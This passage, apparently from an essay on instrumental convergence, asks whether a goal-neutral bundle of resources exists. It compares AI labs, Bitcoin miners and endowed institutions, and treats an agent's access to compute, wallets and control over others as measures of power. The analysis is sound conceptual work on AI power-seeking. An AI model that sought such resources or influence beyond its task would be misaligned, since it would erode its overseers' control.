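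Counting access as a separate resource would often count the same thing twice. An account with a GPU allowance gives an agent compute, and the key to a digital wallet gives it money. A test of neutrality should therefore record what an agent's access lets it use, such as hours of processor time or dollars. It should separately record permissions to control other agents or people, because these are closer to influence.

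### AI companies as a comparison

The similarity between AI companies' holdings doesn't show whether a goal-neutral bundle exists. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their rivals all gather chips, electricity, capital and political access, but they also make much the same product, large general-purpose models, and sell it to many of the same customers. Agents with the same goal, such as two that both want paperclips, would build up the same stocks whether or not the bundle exists.

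The companies describe their missions differently, but they all pursue them by building more capable models. They also compete, so if one buys twice as many chips, its rivals may have to do the same to keep their customers, even if all of them would prefer to spend less.

Companies with different products make a better comparison. Bitcoin miners could reuse their power sites for AI but not their chips, which suggests that power sites are more neutral than processors, at least between two industries that both run computers around the clock. This comparison doesn't show what a company would buy to produce ships or forests.

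Hospitals, universities and churches have very different goals, but those with large endowments all tend to hold shares, bonds and property. Some refuse to own oil or tobacco companies, but few buy only assets related to their work. This pattern is roughly what Fisher's theorem predicts. It supports the view that money is goal-neutral, but it doesn't show that these institutions would build the same factories if they had to run an economy themselves.
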